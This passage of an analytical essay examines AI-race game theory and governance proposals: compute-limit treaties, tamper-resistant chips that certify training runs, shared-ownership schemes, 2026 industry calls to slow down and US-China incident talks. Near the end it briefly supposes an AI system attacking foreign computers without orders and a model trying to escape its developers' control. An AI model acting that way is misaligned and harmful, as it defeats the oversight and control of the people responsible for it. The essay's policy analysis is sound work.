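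The third danger they describe is that whoever controlled the system could overpower the rest of the country, undermining the democracy the project was meant to defend. This is a good reason for citizens to oppose the project, but it might not deter the leaders in charge of it, who could expect to hold that power themselves.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two states face a trust dilemma, like the one at C = 50, rather than a prisoner's dilemma. I would not take that for granted, because a decisive advantage raises both the value of winning and the harm from losing control. If winning were worth 20 and losing −10, the thresholds in the race-or-stop game would double to 67 and 150, and C = 50 would be a prisoner's dilemma again. Their conclusion holds only if the added harm from losing control outweighs the added value of winning.

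A state might knowingly risk human extinction. For example, the United States might be about to build a superintelligence and believe it has a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. It might also believe that if it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build one, which it considers as bad as losing control. It would then go ahead. Even an imperfect agreement could reverse that decision, for instance by reducing the chance of a Chinese superintelligence to 5 percent.

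### Reasons to race anyway

The simplest reason a state might not stop is that its government may not believe in the danger. Amadori and colleagues describe a "dominance doctrine", whose supporters expect superintelligence soon but think its operators will be able to control it, and a "replacement doctrine", whose supporters expect AI to take over many jobs without giving anybody military supremacy or ending humanity. A government that holds the first view has a strong reason to race. One that holds the second has no special reason to seek superintelligence, but it would resist an agreement that slowed its economy.

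Disagreement about C is enough to keep one state racing. If one government thinks C is 100 and the other thinks it is 20, the first stops and the second races. By its own estimate, the cautious state then gets its worst outcome other than a two-sided race, and everyone faces a 30 percent risk.

A government may also care more about its lead than about joint safety. Rendall and colleagues report that Trump has written "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Roussel and colleagues quote a warning from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, that a unilateral halt would "hand an enormous advantage to China". They reply that a halt can be in a state's own interest if it thinks losing control would be bad enough. But they note that governments are not single rational actors. A president facing an election in two years may prefer this year's economic growth to a reduction in risk that voters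 will never notice.

Finally, each state may suspect the other of cheating. Rendall and colleagues argue that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and that the United States should avoid provoking it. If they are right, an American government that races because it assumes China is already racing could prompt China to start. But the United States might stop alone if it accepted their view and they turned out to be wrong.

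### What an agreement would have to verify

The purpose of inspections depends on C. At C = 50, a state that cheats while its rival stops gets −5 instead of 0, so it has no reason to cheat. Inspections still help by assuring each state that the other sees the situation the same way. At C = 20, a state that cheats undetected gains 4, but if the other state catches it and starts racing too, both get −5.5. Cheating is then worthwhile only if the chance of getting caught is below about 42 percent, assuming that the other state finds out early enough to respond.

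So inspectors might not need to catch every violation. This matters because some violations are much harder to detect than others. States can count advanced chips roughly as they count missiles, since only a few factories make them. Checking what the chips are doing is harder, as critics of MAIM point out.

### MIRI's draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed proposal from Yudkowsky's institute. It would have the United States and China lead a coalition that stops progress toward superintelligence, perhaps for decades, until researchers know how to build it safely. The two countries would form an executive council, which could later admit other countries.

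The main limits concern the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that developers use to train a model:

| Computing used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Below 10^22 FLOP | Unrestricted |

The upper limit on training compute is strict, at about a quarter of what was used for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train another with as much compute as DeepSeek-R1.

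The coalition would find existing chips through sales records, power consumption, inspections, whistleblowers and spies, and would track new ones from the factory. It would forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored building. If each chip does about 10^15 useful operations a second, 16 of them would reach the lower limit in about a week and the upper one in about two years. Someone who linked a hundred such groups with no loss of efficiency could reach the upper limit in a week, so the coalition would also have to watch for people combining small sites.

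Better algorithms are a bigger problem. If developers needed half as much computing each year to reach the same level, a legal training run in five years would match one that uses 32 times as much computing today. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict some AI research, and check compliance partly through interviews and whistleblowers. I find this the weakest part of the proposal, because a few people can keep an idea secret more easily than a developer can hide a data center, whose power supply is visible by satellite.

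Both superpowers would have to take part. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but didn't enforce the rules elsewhere, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years. The coalition would sanction countries that refused to join and, if necessary, disrupt their projects, which would renew the risk of war.

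They admit that the treaty would give up useful AI and the American lead, and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. They also say that the political will for it does not exist. They think it would have been technically sufficient in late 2025, but that further progress in AI could make it less effective.

### Chips that certify their own use

Inspectors who could see everything in a rival's data center could also steal its secrets. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose a way to avoid this. Each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a second processor that monitors whatever enters and leaves. This processor would sign statements about the chip's work with a secret cryptographic key. A large group of chips could then jointly certify, without revealing anything else about the model, that a training run stayed below 10^24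 FLOP. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the enclosure would erase the key and could also destroy the chip.

The same processor could enforce rules as well as report on them. It might halt a training run that exceeded the limit, or stop working unless several governments renewed its license. A country that abandoned the agreement would then have to manufacture new chips, because its existing ones would still enforce the rules. That would give the other countries time to react.

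Each side would worry that the other had hidden a weakness in the design. In *Part III* of the same series, Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest that the rival blocs could each build their own version of the processor, and the chip would lock if the two disagreed. Inspectors would also take apart a random sample of finished devices. If they examined one in a thousand, they would have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one from a batch of 1,000 compromised devices, but about a 10 percent chance if there were 100. Sampling therefore protects fairly well against secret training runs, which need many chips, but much less well against theft, since a single compromised device might be enough to copy a model.

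The special chips could certify only their own work, so states would still need to search for ordinary chips. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that several technical problems remain and early versions might be less secure. A serious flaw would be worse than having no system if one state discovered it and secretly removed the restrictions on its own chips while every other state's chips remained restricted.

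### Safety without a balance of power

Aarne and Petrie point out that their proposed agreement could prevent loss of control and still leave states afraid of one another. Suppose every American and Chinese AI system were perfectly safe, but AI made one economy grow by 20 percent a year and the other by 10 percent. If the two economies started out equal, one would be 2.4 times the size of the other after ten years. The weaker state would have the same reason for a preventive war as before, and fear of losing control would no longer deter it.

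Aarne and Petrie distinguish two kinds of promise that might help. A balance-of-power guarantee would keep the states roughly equal, for example by capping each country's total computing power, making the leader share its best models, or letting each side veto the other's largest training runs. A sovereignty guarantee would let the leader pull ahead as long as it did not threaten the other's survival. The leader might promise, for example, not to build a missile defense that could stop nuclear retaliation.

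A country that expected to win would prefer to offer the second kind, and one that expected to lose would want the first. The weaker state would have to insist on the first kind early. If it accepted a promise about missile defense and the leader later invented another way to disarm it, the weaker state would have much less power to renegotiate.

MIRI's proposed treaty would do more than safety rules to preserve the balance of power, because it would stop both countries from developing more advanced AI. But the country with more chips could still run more copies of existing models, and might get richer from doing so.

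### Yudkowsky's halt and Bostrom's late pause

Yudkowsky wants governments to halt development now, for as long as necessary. Bostrom assumes in his recent proposals that development will continue. In a 2025 working paper, *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, he suggests that companies develop AGI under government rules and that people and governments worldwide be able to buy shares in them. He considers this arrangement very imperfect but more practical than an international laboratory, especially if AGI is only a few years away.

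Shared ownership could make a race less tempting. If it transferred 2 points from the winner to the loser in the race-or-stop game, winning would be worth 8 points and losing −3. States would then stop together at C = 27 instead of 33, and alone at C = 55 instead of 75. Shared ownership would do less to ease military rivalry. Chinese shareholders in an American company might receive dividends, but they would not control its systems, and the American government could seize their shares during a crisis.

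Bostrom's 2026 paper on timing departs further from Yudkowsky's position. Under many of the assumptions Bostrom tries, the best plan is to move quickly until AGI is nearly ready, then pause briefly before using it fully. He summarizes this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Researchers may learn more in a month with the actual system than in a year of preparing for it, and a short pause would delay medical benefits less than a long one.

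Rivalry makes this plan hard to carry out. The pause would come when the leader was closest to winning and had the most to lose by waiting. Rivals would also struggle to tell from outside whether a laboratory had really stopped, which was Abecassis's objection to the red lines in MAIM. Yudkowsky's halt would be easier to check because it would begin with factories and data centers, but it would cost far more and last far longer. A late pause therefore seems to need as much preparation between governments as an early one, even though it would last only months.

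They also disagree about whether the pause would work. Bostrom's pause comes at the most useful time if researchers can learn how to control a stronger system by studying one too weak to take over. Otherwise, it comes too late to help much.

### The calls to slow down in 2026

In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter stating that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (Fortune, 2026). They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, as TheZvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

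Some of their employers soon went further. In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). The same month, Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve AI more slowly so that work on its risks could keep up. He wanted companies to give outside evaluators access like an employee's, democratic governments to work with industry on the pace of AI, and the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports.

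*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes laws that would require risk assessments, audits and evaluators inside companies, and would limit how fast AI could improve itself. One proposal would make companies wait before using a new model to help build the next. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait and postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. The law Amodei wants would require a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026).

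Amodei opposes a full pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that companies can build it safely, though he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. So he and Yudkowsky disagree largely about facts. His two aims for China are also in tension. Export controls would preserve an American lead, giving the United States time to be careful. But in the model by Roussel and colleagues, a larger gap also gives the laggard more reason to race while the leader is careful.

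Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favorably to the September essay, but others did not. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei, its chief executive, asked everyone to slow down. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that the November proposals were poorly received outside the company.

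A company might ask for a slowdown to catch up in a race it expects to lose, or to keep its lead. The motive would matter less if someone else wrote the rules and checked compliance, which is roughly what Karpf wants. The companies' position resembles the prisoner's dilemma between states. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that none of them believes it can risk slowing down alone. But a government could make all the companies slow down at once, and states have no government above them.

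### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China agreed to new talks on AI safety at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. According to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former American officials supported the talks partly because the talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and weaknesses. China presumably hoped to learn the same about the United States.

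In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for the US and China to warn each other about AI incidents. The Americans kept export controls out of the discussion (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). The two countries held their first dialogue on AI as part of their trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). During Xi Jinping's state visit later that month, they agreed to continue the dialogue in November and set up a channel for reporting incidents (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026).

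On November 10, a week before Trump and Xi were due to meet in Shenzhen, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. The dialogue includes no commitment to slow down (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026). In mid-November the governments had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

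None of this verifies that anyone has stopped. A warning channel could still be useful if an American system attacked Chinese computers without orders, since an early warning would be more believable than a denial afterward. The channel could also change how each government sees the danger. If Chinese officials learned that an American model had tried to escape its developers' control, they might worry more about their own models, and a government that had put C at 20 might raise it to 50.

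Rival states would first have to believe that the danger was real. Aarne and Petrie warn that a rival may treat an unproven claim about a dangerous model as a trick to make it slow down. They suggest that special chips could keep records of a model's behavior that the other side could check. Until something like that exists, an American official who calls Beijing about a runaway system will have to persuade people who have good reason to be suspicious.
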